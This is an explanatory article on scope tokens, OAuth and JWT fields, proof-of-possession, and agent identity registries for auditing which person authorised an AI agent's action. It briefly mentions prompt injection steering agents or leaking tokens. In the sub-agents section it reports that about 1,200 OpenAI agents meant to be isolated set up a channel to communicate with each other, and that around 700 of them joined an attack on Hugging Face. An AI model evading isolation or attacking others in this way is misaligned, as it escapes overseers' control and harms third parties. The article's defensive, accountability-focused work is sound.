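# Scope tokens and agent identity registries: tracing which credentials authorised an AI agent's action

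## What do scope tokens and agent identity registries do?

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to decide what to do and acts by calling other systems, for example to read a mailbox, change a database record or pay a bill. Those systems normally require a credential, which is data that proves who the caller is or what the caller may do. A scope token is a short-lived credential that specifies what its holder may do, who issued it and on whose behalf the holder uses it. An agent identity registry is a record of known agents, with their keys, responsible owners and status over time. An auditor can use both, together with the logs of the systems involved, to trace an agent's action back to the person or organisation that authorised it.

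Scope tokens and agent identity registries are needed because people often share their own logins with agents. An employee who wants an agent to deal with her email gives it her password, or lets it run in a browser where she is already logged in. The mail system then records everything the agent does under her name. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, calls this an auditability gap because logs often record a call an agent made on a user's behalf in the same way as a call the user made herself.

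The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026), written by a group within the foundation for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), ranks credential sharing between people and agents as the most pressing security threat to agent systems today, ahead of any new technical exploit. Members of the group report private equity firms whose AI assistants log in to document stores and email as one of the partners to vet acquisitions, and insurers whose agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. These practitioners' anecdotes include no names or counts, so they show that the practice exists in places where records matter a good deal, but not how common it is. If one of those agents does something it should not, perhaps because a hostile instruction in a document steered it, investigators cannot tell from the logs whether the person or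 the agent acted.

Part of this problem predates AI agents. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the main internet standard for giving one program limited access to another, lists several problems with giving passwords to outside applications. The application gets far more access than it needs. The user cannot limit how long the access lasts, and she can cut off one application only by changing the password, which cuts off all of them. OAuth instead gives the application its own credential. In Hardt's example, a printing service fetches a customer's pictures from a photo-sharing site without learning her password.

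### A refund at a shop

In an invented example, Ada works in customer service at an online shop. A customer has returned a £42 kettle, and at 14:02 Ada instructs the shop's AI agent, agent-17, to refund order 8841. At 14:03 the shop's payment system sends £42 back to the customer's card.

Ada is the principal, the person on whose behalf the agent acts. The payment system is the service, which uses two checks to decide whether to carry out the request or refuse it. Authentication establishes who is asking, and authorisation establishes whether that party may do this particular thing. As South notes, using an agent doubles the authentication step, because somebody has to verify that the software is agent-17, and somebody has to verify Ada and capture her decision to delegate the task.

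The two checks are easy to confuse. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, warns that knowing which software sent a request helps very little in deciding whether to allow it. The shop's payment system could have perfect proof that agent-17 is calling and still have no grounds for paying out on order 8841. Flanagan adds that a service can also establish an agent's authority without learning who granted it.

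Under OAuth the service leaves the granting of authority to an issuer, which the standard calls an authorisation server. In Ada's case the exchange would run roughly as follows:

1. Agent-17 asks for authority to make the refund.
2. The issuer authenticates Ada and obtains her approval.
3. The issuer authenticates agent-17 and creates an access token, a string of characters that stands for a specific permission with a limited life.
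4. Agent-17 presents the token to the payment system.
5. The payment system checks the token and, if it is valid, makes the refund.

The token's scope is the set of operations, resources and limits that its permission covers. Here the issuer might allow the agent to make one refund of up to £42 on order 8841 within the next five minutes. Ada can delegate to the agent only the authority that the shop has given her, so the issuer would also have to check the shop's rules on who may make refunds.

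An API key is a cruder credential. An API (application programming interface) lets programs use a service, and the key is a secret string that the service accepts from whoever holds it, typically for months or years and for everything the account behind it can do. The OpenID Foundation wants organisations to treat such keys as deprecated, but it acknowledges in its response that in March 2026 direct access to most language models, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic, still required one.

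The difference shows up in the log. Suppose that agent-17 shares a single API key with several other programs at the shop. The payment system would record something like this:

```
14:03:10  caller=backoffice-key  action=refund  order=8841
          amount=42.00  result=ok
```

An auditor learns from this entry only that some holder of the key made the refund, which could be agent-17, another program, or a person who had copied the key. Ada does not appear. SC Media's *Why AI Agents Need an Identity Model, Not Just an API Key* gives a similar example from an expenses system, where the log reads "agent-service-account called expenses-api" and omits whose expense claim triggered the call. If agent-17 had used Ada's own login, the entry would read `caller=ada`, which is arguably worse than leaving the actor unidentified because it points the auditor to the wrong one.

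Now give agent-17 a credential of its own, and have it present the token that the issuer made for Ada's request:

```
14:03:10  actor=agent-17  on_behalf_of=ada  token=t-5520
          scope=refund:order-8841:max-42.00
          action=refund  order=8841  amount=42.00  result=ok
```

As a remedy, South proposes a credential with separate identifiers for the human and the agent, so that the component that checks the request can log both. A separate login for the agent identifies only the agent. If agent-17 signed in under its own name with a credential that didn't mention Ada, the auditor would know which agent paid out but would have to look elsewhere for the person who asked.

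The improvement also depends on the agent using the API. Some agents instead operate a browser or desktop directly, clicking and typing as a person would, and South regards their actions as nearly impossible to tell from the user's own. A token that the payment API would check doesn't help with these agents, because their requests never pass through the API.

### Four questions for the auditor

An auditor investigating the refund has to find out which agent acted, for whom, with what permission, and whether that permission was in force at the time. Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* calls for evidence of the permissions, token scope and time limits that applied when the action occurred, because the access an agent received at deployment may differ from what it could use when it acted. The token, the registry and the logs each provide part of this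 information.

| Question | Token | Registry | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which agent acted? | Carries the identifier agent-17 | Links agent-17 to its keys and its owner | Place agent-17 at the payment system at 14:03 |
| For whom? | Names Ada as principal | Names the agent's owner, who may be someone else | Hold the issuer's record of Ada's approval |
| With what permission? | Carries the scope | In some designs, lists the agent's standing limits | Hold the request and the policy behind the grant |
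| Was it in force? | Gives the expiry time | Gives the agent's status at 14:03 | Hold any revocation, and the service's decision to accept |

The auditor relies mainly on the token to answer the second and third questions. Its weakness is that token t-5520 records only what the issuer granted at 14:02 and doesn't change afterwards. If Ada's manager withdrew the agent's authority thirty seconds later, the token would still show a life of five minutes. The auditor would find the withdrawal in the issuer's logs, or in the registry if the manager had suspended agent-17 altogether, and would then have to check whether the payment system could have received notice of it before making the payment.

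Even a complete set of answers doesn't show what Ada meant. South observes that clicking a button marked "refund" is a clear and auditable grant of intent, whereas an agent has to interpret free text, images or recordings to work out how much authority the user is handing over. Suppose Ada had written "sort out the kettle return" and wanted a replacement. Agent-17 might have requested a token for a refund instead. If the issuer did not ask her to approve the specific request, none of the four answers would reveal the mistake.

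### Why a name needs a registry behind it

An identity such as "Agent-17" is only a label until somebody can say what it refers to. The Non-Human Identity Management Group, which works on credentials for software, holds that every such identity needs an authoritative registry and an owner of record, according to *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for agents.

South describes how the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting language models to outside tools, has relied on registration that lets any program sign itself up with a server and receive credentials. Where the sign-up point is public and unauthenticated, the resulting identities have no link to a real developer, organisation or accountable party. An auditor could trace an action to such an identity but not to anyone responsible for it.

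Companies can already do this for human staff with SCIM, a standard for creating, updating and removing user accounts across many systems as people join and leave. A draft extension that South discusses would give agents similar records, with owners and group memberships. In the shop, the entry for agent-17 might name the customer-service manager as owner. She keeps the agent running and can have it switched off, but she did not ask for the refund on order 8841, so an auditor needs her name as well as Ada's.

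The label also has to distinguish between running copies of the same agent. If the shop runs six copies of agent-17 at once, the entry in the payment log fits all of them. Flanagan reports that OAuth's client identifiers have not always distinguished precisely between a piece of software and one running instance of it, and that the standards groups working on OAuth and on the identity of running software have been discussing the difference. The OpenID Foundation counts at least five identities in an agent system: the code, the running instance, the context that shapes its behaviour, the holder of the credential and the subject for whom it acts.

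Some proposals would have the registry do more. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes a company that issues limited tokens to its agents, so that one instance can read email but not send money, while another can approve purchases of up to $100. A public registry would hold those permissions, each tied to a particular key, and a business could check an agent's authority before agreeing to anything. The word "registry" is also used for the MCP registries that South describes, which are catalogues of tools that agents can connect to and do not identify the agents.

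### The nearest standard objects

"Scope token" is a descriptive term that no standard defines. The closest object in wide use is the OAuth access token from Ada's example. Hardt's definition gives it a scope and a lifetime but doesn't specify how long the lifetime should be. Members of the OpenID Foundation's group have seen production systems that store tokens with four-month lifetimes for agents to use, which effectively makes them API keys. The foundation advises that tokens for most agent operations should expire within minutes.

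Transaction tokens fit the description more closely. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) defines a signed token that lasts minutes or less and must include the principal, the scope, a transaction identifier and the program that requested the token. The text is still a working draft of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which also publishes OAuth. Each token is valid only inside one trust domain, a group of systems under common security controls, so the shop could use one between its own systems but could not send it to an outside bank. In the draft's own example, the requesting program is the gateway that received the call, so an auditor checking the token for Ada's refund might find the gateway named but not agent-17. A separate IETF draft proposes an extra field for information about agents.

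Capability tokens are another approach, in which holding the token proves authority. South explains that formats such as Macaroons and Biscuits let a holder make a more restricted copy and pass it on without contacting the issuer. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) applies the idea to a group of agents that plan a holiday and make the bookings. Restricted copies make tracing harder because the issuer has no log entry for them.

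Official guidance on which of these to use for agents is at an early stage. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked industry how to tell agents from people in access systems, how to link agents to particular users and how to tie an agent's actions to a human authorisation. According to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, an Identiverse conference session on the results, the paper drew more than 600 formal responses, and the demonstration project they are meant to shape was still being planned.

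## What does a scope token contain, and how is it issued?

Issuing a token for Ada's refund takes six steps. Suppose the kettle cost €42. Just before 10 a.m. on 5 October 2026, Ada asks agent-17 to refund order 8841. The shop's rules let the agent add return postage, up to a total of €50. The issuer creates the token at 10:00:00, and it expires at 10:05:00.

### From request to token

1. Agent-17 authenticates to the issuer. It has a pair of linked cryptographic keys: a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that the shop has on file. It signs a message with the private key, and the issuer checks the signature with the public key.
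2. The issuer looks up agent-17 in the registry and confirms that nobody has suspended it or withdrawn its key.
3. The issuer finds Ada's grant, which is the record of what she approved. It confirms that the grant covers a refund on order 8841 and that Ada herself may make refunds.
4. The issuer applies the shop's policy to set the scope. If agent-17 has asked for more than Ada approved or the rules allow, the issuer can refuse or grant less.
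5. The issuer fills in the token's fields, including a unique identifier, and signs the result.
6. The issuer logs the issuance event and then releases the token to the agent.

The issuer should log a token before releasing it. If the issuer released the token first and its log then failed, agent-17 would hold a working token with no record that it had been issued.

OAuth standardises the messages between the agent and the issuer but leaves the log entry to whoever runs the issuer. To reconstruct the decision later, an auditor needs an entry with at least the following:

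- the token identifier, the time of issue and the expiry time
- the agent's identifier, the running instance and a fingerprint of the key that it used
- the principal, with a reference to the approval and the wording that she saw
- the scope that the agent requested and the scope that the issuer granted
- the service that may accept the token
- the agent's registry status as the issuer found it
- the version of the policy that the issuer applied, and the result
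- the identifier of the key that signed the token

The policy version is easy to forget, but an auditor needs it to know which rules applied when the token was issued. If the shop cuts the refund limit to €30 in November, an auditor who tests October's token against the current rules will wrongly conclude that the issuer made a mistake. The gap between the requested and granted scope is also useful, since an agent that asked for €500 and got €50 may have misread its instructions.

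The log entry shouldn't include the token itself, because anyone who could read the log could then use the token until it expired. On 15 September 2026, NIST and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the final version of NIST Interagency Report 8587, which is voluntary US guidance on protecting tokens (NIST, 2026). According to *CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens* (Mascellino, 2026), tokens and any personal data inside them must never appear in logs under this guidance.

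The rule on personal data complicates tracing, because the issuance event has to identify Ada. The shop could use an account number, user-3107, in both the token and the log, and keep her name in the staff directory. Whether that satisfies the rule depends on what counts as personal data, since anyone with access to the directory can still link the number to Ada.

Usually the agent receives the token and makes the call itself, but *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a prototype in which an agent that proposes changes to cloud infrastructure isn't supposed to hold any credential that could make them. The agent proposes a change, such as opening a port in a firewall, and a separate approval system signs a certificate for exactly that change. A program called the broker then checks that the request matches the certificate, that the certificate is still valid and unused,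 and that the infrastructure hasn't changed materially since the approval. If every check passes, the broker obtains a credential for that change only, makes the change and signs a record of the outcome.

The broker also signs a record when a check fails, giving the reason for the refusal. Ordinary issuers would benefit from doing the same, because a run of refused requests may be the earliest sign that somebody has tampered with an agent. The rest of the design is harder to adopt, because it protects the infrastructure only if the cloud platform rejects every change that bypasses the broker. The developers also ran the published tests themselves.

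### The fields of the refund token

Many issuers write tokens in the JSON Web Token format (JWT), a set of named fields that the standard calls claims. A first version of the token for Ada's refund could have nine:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | issuer.shop.example | The issuer that created the token |
| `sub` | user-3107 | The principal, Ada |
| `aud` | payments.shop.example | The only service that should accept the token |
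| `client_id` | agent-17 | The software that requested the token |
| `scope` | refunds.write | What the holder may do |
| `iat` | 10:00:00 | Time of issue |
| `exp` | 10:05:00 | Expiry time |
| `jti` | t-5520 | The token identifier, which leads to the issuance event |
| `cnf` | fingerprint of agent-17's key | The key that the holder must prove it has |

A real token would contain the issuer's full web address and record times in seconds since the start of 1970. If the shop's clocks run on UTC, `iat` would be 1791194400 and `exp` would be 300 higher.

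Tracing depends on both `sub` and `client_id`. RFC 9068, the IETF's profile for OAuth access tokens in this format, requires both fields, but they can contain the same name. If agent-17 requests a token for itself, with no user involved, the issuer normally puts the agent's identifier in `sub` as well, so the token has every required field but doesn't name Ada. When one agent passes work to another, a further field called `act` can name the agent that is acting.

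Unlike `client_id`, the `cnf` field can distinguish the six running copies of agent-17 if each copy has its own key and the issuer logs which copy registered which key.

Galluzzo and Regenscheid (2025), in *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*, the draft of the NIST report, require every token to contain at least eight items: the issuer, the subject or client, the audience, the time of issue, the validity period, a unique identifier, the time of the last login and a signature. The list reflects its source, NIST's rules for passing login information between organisations. It accepts either a subject or a client, and it omits scope, although Galluzzo and Regenscheid elsewhere tell issuers to limit scope to the minimum necessary. An auditor could therefore have a token that meets all eight requirements and still be unable to tell who delegated the task or what they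 allowed the agent to do.

The refund token could usefully include Ada's login time, which would show whether she had signed in that morning or the agent was using a session from the week before.

### Checking a signed token, or looking up an opaque one

A signed JWT has three parts: a header, the fields and the signature. The header identifies the signing algorithm and the key. To make the signature, the issuer computes a short digest of the header and fields and applies its private key to that digest. The payment system uses the issuer's published public key to check whether the signature matches the header and fields. If agent-17 had changed `exp` to give itself another hour, the digest would be different and the check would fail.

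The payment system can run this test without asking the issuer about that token, but it has more to check. Biometric Update's *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* reports that the final guidance recommends verifying the signing key, issuer, audience and validity period before giving access. The payment system would also need to confirm that the scope covers the refund.

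The Storm-0558 intrusion shows why a service must check which key signed a token as well as whether the signature is valid. Attackers used a Microsoft signing key meant for consumer accounts to forge tokens for business and government accounts. Microsoft's systems accepted the forgeries because of a validation failure, and Mascellino reports that the attackers took more than 60,000 emails from one agency.

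A token forged this way passes the service's check, but an auditor can detect it by searching the issuer's log for its `jti`. The search would return nothing, because the issuer never issued the token. If the forger had copied a real token's identifier, the search would return an entry whose details probably didn't match. The payment system does not compare the token with the log when it accepts it, so someone has to do this separately.

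With an opaque token, the issuer instead gives the agent a random string and keeps the fields in its own database. When agent-17 presents the string, the payment system sends it to the issuer, which returns the fields and whether the token is still active. In OAuth, this lookup is called introspection.

Each check of an opaque token requires an extra call to the issuer, and the payment system has to stop making refunds if the issuer is unavailable. But the issuer can cancel an opaque token in one place, and because every check goes through the issuer, the auditor gets a second trace of the token's use. Anyone who obtains a signed token can read its contents, because signing doesn't encrypt the fields. The shop might reasonably choose opaque tokens for large refunds and signed ones for everything else. The new NIST guidance would help it mainly with the signed ones. Help Net Security's *NIST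 and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) notes that the report mainly covers tokens signed with a private key and checked with a public one.

### From "refunds.write" to one refund of at most €50

The scope in the table is far too broad. It permits refunds in general, so agent-17 could use the token to refund any order, for any amount the payment system accepts. At one request a second, it could make 300 refunds before 10:05:00. An auditor would find that the token authorised all of them, although Ada asked for only one refund, on a kettle.

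An OAuth scope is a list of short text labels whose meaning the issuer defines. The shop could invent a label such as `refund:order-8841:max-50.00`, but then every service would need the same private rules for taking the label apart. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, provide a more orderly way. Their standard, RFC 9396, adds a parameter called `authorization_details` that carries structured data about the permission. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post on agent identity, attributes the standard to concern about scopes that were static and coarse. Agent-17's request could include this:

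```
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "shop_refund",
  "actions": ["create"],
  "identifier": "order-8841",
  "max_amount": { "currency": "EUR", "value": "50.00" },
  "max_uses": 1
}]
```

The `type` field identifies the rules that the issuer and the payment system use to read the other fields. RFC 9396 supplies some common field names, including `actions` and `identifier`, and the shop defines any others it needs, here `max_amount` and `max_uses`. The issuer can show Ada the order number and the limit when it asks for her approval. It then copies the version of these fields that it granted into the token.

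The issuer should remove `refunds.write` at the same time. If it left both in the token, an older part of the payment system that reads only `scope` would find a general permission to make refunds.

The payment system has to enforce these limits. A refund of €60 fails the amount test and one of €42 passes, but a second refund of €42 would pass too, so the system also has to remember that it has already accepted t-5520. He and Yu solve the same problem by writing each certificate's single-use number to a database before the broker obtains a credential. The database rejects duplicates, so two simultaneous requests with the same certificate cannot both succeed.

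Some platforms cannot enforce a narrow limit. In He and Yu's firewall example, the approved change opens port 443 to one range of addresses. The permission system of Amazon Web Services (AWS) can restrict a credential to changing one set of firewall rules, but it may not be able to restrict which port the holder opens. The broker therefore sends such requests through a proxy that checks the port and address range against the certificate. If neither the platform nor a proxy can enforce a limit, the broker refuses to act. Other issuers would do well to follow that rule, since an unenforced €50 limit would mislead the auditor into thinking that a control was in place.

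Structured permissions also require both sides to know the format in advance. Zehavi (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, notes that RFC 9396 doesn't define a way to describe the available permission types, so developers have to agree on them separately. This is manageable within one organisation, but an agent using a new service can't know that the service expects `max_amount`. Zehavi's draft would let the agent look up the format and would have the service specify what was missing when it refuses a request.

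### Tying the token to a key

Without `cnf`, the refund token would be a bearer token, one that works for whoever presents it. NIST warns that people often leave API keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. An agent can also leak a token that is in its language model's input, because a hostile instruction in an email could cause the model to output it.

A sender-constrained token works only for a party that can prove it holds a particular private key. One way to set this up is Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), which the IETF standardised as RFC 9449. When agent-17 requests its token, it sends a signed message that contains its public key, and the issuer puts a fingerprint of that key in the token's `cnf` claim. For the refund, the agent signs a new message, called a proof, which contains the request type, the address it is calling, the current time, a unique identifier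 and a digest of the token.

The payment system checks the proof's signature and confirms that the key matches the fingerprint in `cnf`. It also confirms that the proof is recent and belongs to this token and this address. It can refuse a repeated proof if it keeps a list of the proof identifiers it has seen.

Mutual TLS, which RFC 8705 adapts for OAuth, ties the token to the agent's key through the network connection. TLS is the protocol that encrypts web traffic. Normally only the server presents a certificate, a signed document that ties a public key to a name, but in mutual TLS the agent presents one too and proves that it has the matching private key. The issuer puts a fingerprint of the agent's certificate in `cnf`, and the payment system compares it with the certificate on the current connection. The agent doesn't need a new proof for every request. But many companies have a gateway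 that ends the encrypted connection before traffic reaches the service, and the gateway must then pass on the certificate details reliably. DPoP avoids this problem because its proof travels with the request.

With either method, a thief who finds only the token in a log or a chat transcript can't use it. A thief who intercepts a token together with an unused DPoP proof may be able to use the pair once, at the same address, for a short time. The proof doesn't cover the body of the request, so the thief could change the amount, but the limit in `authorization_details` would still restrict any refund to at most €50 on order 8841.

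Neither method helps if the attacker controls the agent. Someone who has broken into the machine can make agent-17 sign anything, and an agent that has followed a hostile instruction will sign its requests as usual. NIST therefore claims only that DPoP can mitigate many thefts. An auditor can tell from a log entry with a verified proof that the caller had agent-17's key as well as its token, but not why agent-17 made the call.

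### How long should the token last?

A short lifetime limits how long a thief can use a stolen token, but agents that work continuously then need new tokens more often. If N agents are always busy and each token lasts L seconds, the issuer has to create N/L tokens a second. A thief who steals a token at a random point in its life has L/2 seconds left on average. For 10,000 busy agents, the figures are:

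| Lifetime | Average time left after a theft | Tokens the issuer creates per second |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 30 seconds | 167 |
| 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 33 |
| 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 11 |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 3 |

The last column assumes agents renew their tokens all day. If the issuer creates a token for each action, as it does for Ada's refund, the load depends on the number of actions. A shorter lifetime then adds no load unless tokens expire before agents can use them.

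Agents are prone to that problem because they may pause to reason, wait for another system or retry a failed step. If agent-17 obtained its token at 10:00 and then spent six minutes confirming that the kettle had reached the warehouse, the token would have expired by the time the agent reached the payment system at 10:06. Clock errors also matter more for short-lived tokens. If the payment system's clock runs 20 seconds fast, a 60-second token loses a third of its lifetime.

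The simplest remedy is for the agent to request the token only when it is ready to act. For longer tasks, the issuer can also provide a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that the agent exchanges for new access tokens. Galluzzo and Regenscheid note that this lets a provider cut an agent off at the next renewal without making every access token revocable. They recommend extra controls, such as compromise detection and device registration, where software uses refresh tokens without a person present. For high-risk applications, they advise providers to consider single-use tokens. Each renewal produces a new token with a new `jti`, so the log should link all of them to the same grant from Ada.

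Platforms may not allow the lifetime a designer wants. He and Yu request the shortest credential the AWS Security Token Service offers, which lasts 900 seconds. If the change takes two seconds, the credential remains usable for almost 15 minutes afterwards, and the prototype relies on narrow permissions and its proxy to limit what a thief could do with it. For Kubernetes, a system that runs software across groups of machines, they report requesting tokens that last 60 seconds. Kubernetes' documentation gives a minimum of ten minutes for such tokens, so a standard installation probably wouldn't grant the request. Until somebody reproduces it, the 60-second figure is best read as the lifetime the prototype requests.

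The final NIST report is less strict and, according to Mascellino, lets access and identity tokens last up to one hour. Galluzzo and Regenscheid had recommended the same limit in the draft, but admitted that a single threshold was very hard to set. They wanted cloud providers to let customers configure the lifetime, and allowed for adjustments where a system could revoke tokens, detect theft or tie tokens to a key. Members of the OpenID Foundation's group have seen four-month tokens in production, which last nearly 3,000 times as long as the NIST limit.

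The revision changed more about the keys that sign tokens. According to Biometric Update, the draft would have required high-impact federal systems to sign tokens in dedicated hardware modules, but the final version also accepts other isolated environments. The final version recommends that these systems use a signing key for no more than 90 days. According to Mascellino, the report applies to the signed tokens that AI agents use but does not cover the wider risks of agent access, for which NIST and CISA are still developing guidelines.

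Five minutes is a reasonable lifetime for the refund token because it is well inside the NIST limit and leaves time for a retry. The token's scope matters more than its lifetime here. A thief who stole a 60-second bearer token for `refunds.write` could make 60 refunds at one per second, while a token limited to one refund on order 8841 could cost the shop at most €50, even if it lasted an hour.

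## What does an agent identity registry record, and who runs it?

The shop's issuer looked up agent-17 in the registry before creating the refund token, to find the agent's key and confirm that nobody had suspended the agent. An auditor may consult the same entry months later, when the agent has a different key or owner, or no longer runs. She needs to know what the entry contained at 10:00 on 5 October 2026.

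### What an entry contains

At that moment the shop's entry might have looked like this:

| Field | Value | Use to the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | agent-17 | Matches `client_id` in the token |
| Public key | K1 | Checks the agent's signatures |
| Responsible owner | user-2040, the customer-service manager | Identifies who runs the agent and can stop it |
| Software version | 3.1 | Shows which code and language model ran |
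| Permitted uses | Refunds of up to €50 | Sets the most that any token should allow |
| Status | Active | Shows whether the issuer should have dealt with it |
| Dated changes | Enrolled 2 March 2026 | Shows when each value took effect |

The permitted uses are standing limits, so they are wider than any one token's scope. The issuer can check a request against them before checking what Ada approved.

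Proposed formats omit some of these fields. Microsoft's *AgentMesh Identity and Trust* (2026), a draft specification for managing groups of agents, requires an identifier, a name, a public key with its own identifier, a status and the email address of a human sponsor. The field for permitted capabilities is optional, and there is no field for the software version.

The missing version matters because an agent can change after it is approved. The Kantara Initiative, an industry group for digital identity, warns of "identity drift", in which an agent's capabilities grow while its authorisation stays the same, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*. If the shop had moved agent-17 to a more capable language model in September, an entry without a version would have looked the same as when the manager approved the agent in March.

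### Enrolment, key rotation, suspension and retirement

To enrol agent-17, the shop generates a key pair for it and checks that the agent holds the private key. The registry's operator must then confirm that the named owner exists and has accepted responsibility. Software can do the key check in milliseconds, but the owner check depends on a person's statement or on another record, such as the staff directory.

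Agents replace their keys from time to time, which limits how long a stolen key is useful. AgentMesh links each new key to the old one with a rotation proof, a statement about the new key that the agent signs with the old key. This suits routine replacement, but a thief who has copied the old key can sign such a statement too, so after a theft the owner should approve the new key some other way.

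AgentMesh allows a suspended agent to be reactivated but makes revocation permanent. Reactivation requires an explicit override if the recorded reason for the suspension contains the word "security". A reason such as "stolen key" would not trigger this requirement.

Kantara lists two risks at the end of an agent's life: identities that outlast the agent, and dormant credentials that an attacker can use. The shop should therefore revoke agent-17's keys and grants when it retires the agent. It should keep the registry entry, though, and never reuse the name, because the old payment logs still refer to agent-17.

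Suppose the registry keeps every change to agent-17's entry:

```
2026-03-02  enrolled     owner=user-2040  version=3.1  key=K1
2026-10-12  suspended    reason="duplicate refunds"
2026-10-14  reactivated  version 3.1 -> 3.2
2026-11-02  new key      K1 -> K2
2026-11-20  new owner    user-2040 -> user-2977
2027-01-29  retired      key K2 withdrawn
```

An auditor who investigates Ada's refund in February 2027 can read the first line and see that agent-17 was active, with key K1 and version 3.1, when it made the payment. If the registry stored only the present state, she would find this instead:

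```
agent-17  owner=user-2977  version=3.2  key=K2  status=retired
```

Everything except the identifier is wrong for 5 October. The signature on the refund request wouldn't match K2, so she might suspect forgery. She would question a manager who took over more than six weeks after the payment and test version 3.2, which may no longer have the fault that caused the duplicate refunds.

The AgentMesh record has one status, one date of last change and one reason. The specification provides for keeping old keys, but a product that stored only the record's fields would lose the date of a suspension as soon as somebody lifted it.

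In *Agent Identity Registry System*, an experimental Internet-Draft, Drake (2026) compares an agent's identity to a birth certificate, which nobody can revoke. A registry can withdraw the link between an identity and a particular device, or disable the agent's public name, but the identity and its enrolment record remain, and no other agent ever receives the same identifier. This permanence is useful to an auditor, provided the registry also records the date of each change to the devices and names.

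### Software, running copies and sub-agents

The entry for agent-17 describes a piece of software, and the shop may be running six copies of it. McGuinness (2026), a draft extension to OAuth, explains that companies commonly register one client identifier and run many agents under it at once, one for each user session, task or delegated job. The services that receive the agents' tokens get only the company's identifier.

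*Client Instances Are Actors Not New Clients* gives examples of an instance, such as one copy of a planning agent that started 90 seconds ago with its own temporary key, or a sub-agent that another agent created to do part of its task. A user's login session doesn't count, and neither does a single request to a service, because it happens within an instance.

Notes from a June OAuth meeting (IETF, 2026) distinguish the identifier of an instance from that of its class. The OAuth group discussed the question again at IETF 127 with WIMSE, its counterpart for running software. Flanagan, who followed the discussions, asks what a service needs to know when an agent creates a sub-agent to do part of a task. She argues that some of the possible answers don't concern identity, and that not everyone in a transaction needs every answer. More identifiers also make it easier to link a person's activities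 across services.

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work in isolation set up a channel to communicate with each other. Around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Biometric Update takes these figures from an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems. If all 1,200 agents had shared one registered name, the registry could not have helped anyone tell the 700 from the rest.

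Fully enrolling every copy would be impractical, since some agents exist for only a few seconds. The shop could enrol agent-17 once, then log each copy's key when that copy starts, with a link to the main entry. AgentMesh does something similar for sub-agents. Each sub-agent has a record with its parent's identifier and must inherit the parent's sponsor. An auditor can then trace a sub-agent to a person in one step, although that person may not know the sub-agent exists.

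*How to Count AIs* argues that neither the software nor the running copy is necessarily the right unit to identify. It distinguishes "thin" identity, which ties each action to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which sorts AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals. Penalising an AI system directly, for example by seizing its funds, would require thick identity, because a penalty on the wrong system would deter nothing.

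The article illustrates this with twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna has no effect on Betty. If each twin is satisfied as long as one of them gets what she wants, punishing either alone is useless, and the law has to treat them as a single agent. By the same reasoning, six copies of agent-17 could count as one agent or as six, depending on whether they pursue the same goal, and no one can tell which from their keys.

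The article's solution is the "A-corp", a company that identifiable humans own and AI systems run. The company could act only through a digital certificate, which would tie each action to the company's owners. The AI managers would have a reason to share control only with systems that have the same goals, because any other system might waste or steal the company's money and computing power. Companies that shared control with the wrong systems would go broke, so in the long run the survivors would be coherent units that the law could deal with.

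This prediction is based on incentives, and nobody has yet observed AI-run companies sorting themselves this way. It also assumes that AI systems have goals of their own that penalties can influence. The article cites Jack Balkin for the competing view that the law's task is to divide rights and duties among humans. Thin identity is enough on that view. It is also enough for Ada's refund, because the auditor wants to find the people responsible and doesn't need to deter agent-17.

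### Who vouches for the owner and who can remove the entry

The simplest registry is a company's own directory. Okta, which sells login systems to businesses, made its product for AI agents generally available in April 2026. According to ITmedia's *今の認証セキュリティでAIエージェントの普及を支えられるか*, the product first detects the agents in use inside a company, including those that employees set up without telling anyone, and registers them in the same directory service that manages its staff. The product then controls the agents' connections to other systems with short-lived tokens for each task.

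In this arrangement the employer can vouch for an agent's owner because it already knows its staff, and its administrators can disable the agent's entry. ITmedia also describes a standard in development that would end all of an employee's sessions if somebody hijacked her account, cutting off any agents working on her behalf. The arrangement is weaker when an agent deals with another organisation. An outside bank has no particular reason to trust the shop's directory and may have no access to it.

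Drake's design, which is for agents that deal with strangers, copies the structure of the internet's domain name system. A governance authority would set the rules and accredit the other parties. Registry operators would keep the databases, and competing registrars would enrol agents and issue their tokens.

When an agent enrols, the registrar checks a security chip or similar device containing a key that the manufacturer has certified and nobody can copy. Each device can support only one identity per namespace, which is a section of the registry with its own operator, so 10,000 hardware-backed identities in one namespace would require 10,000 devices. The draft also accepts virtual chips, which cloud providers create in software, and this makes the limit easier to get around. Agents without any hardware can enrol at a lower level of trust.

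The check establishes that a device exists, but not who is responsible for the agent using it. Drake allows for a human operator but doesn't require one, so an auditor could trace an action to a certified chip and find no human operator. The same rule about devices prevents six copies of agent-17 on one server from each having its own hardware-backed identity.

The shared part of this system doesn't exist yet because nobody has set up the governance authority. For now, any organisation with a web domain can run its own registry under the draft's rules. Those rules require the organisation to deposit daily copies of its data with the governance authority, which it can't do until the authority exists. Drake is affiliated with 1id.com, which the draft uses as an example of a self-run registry.

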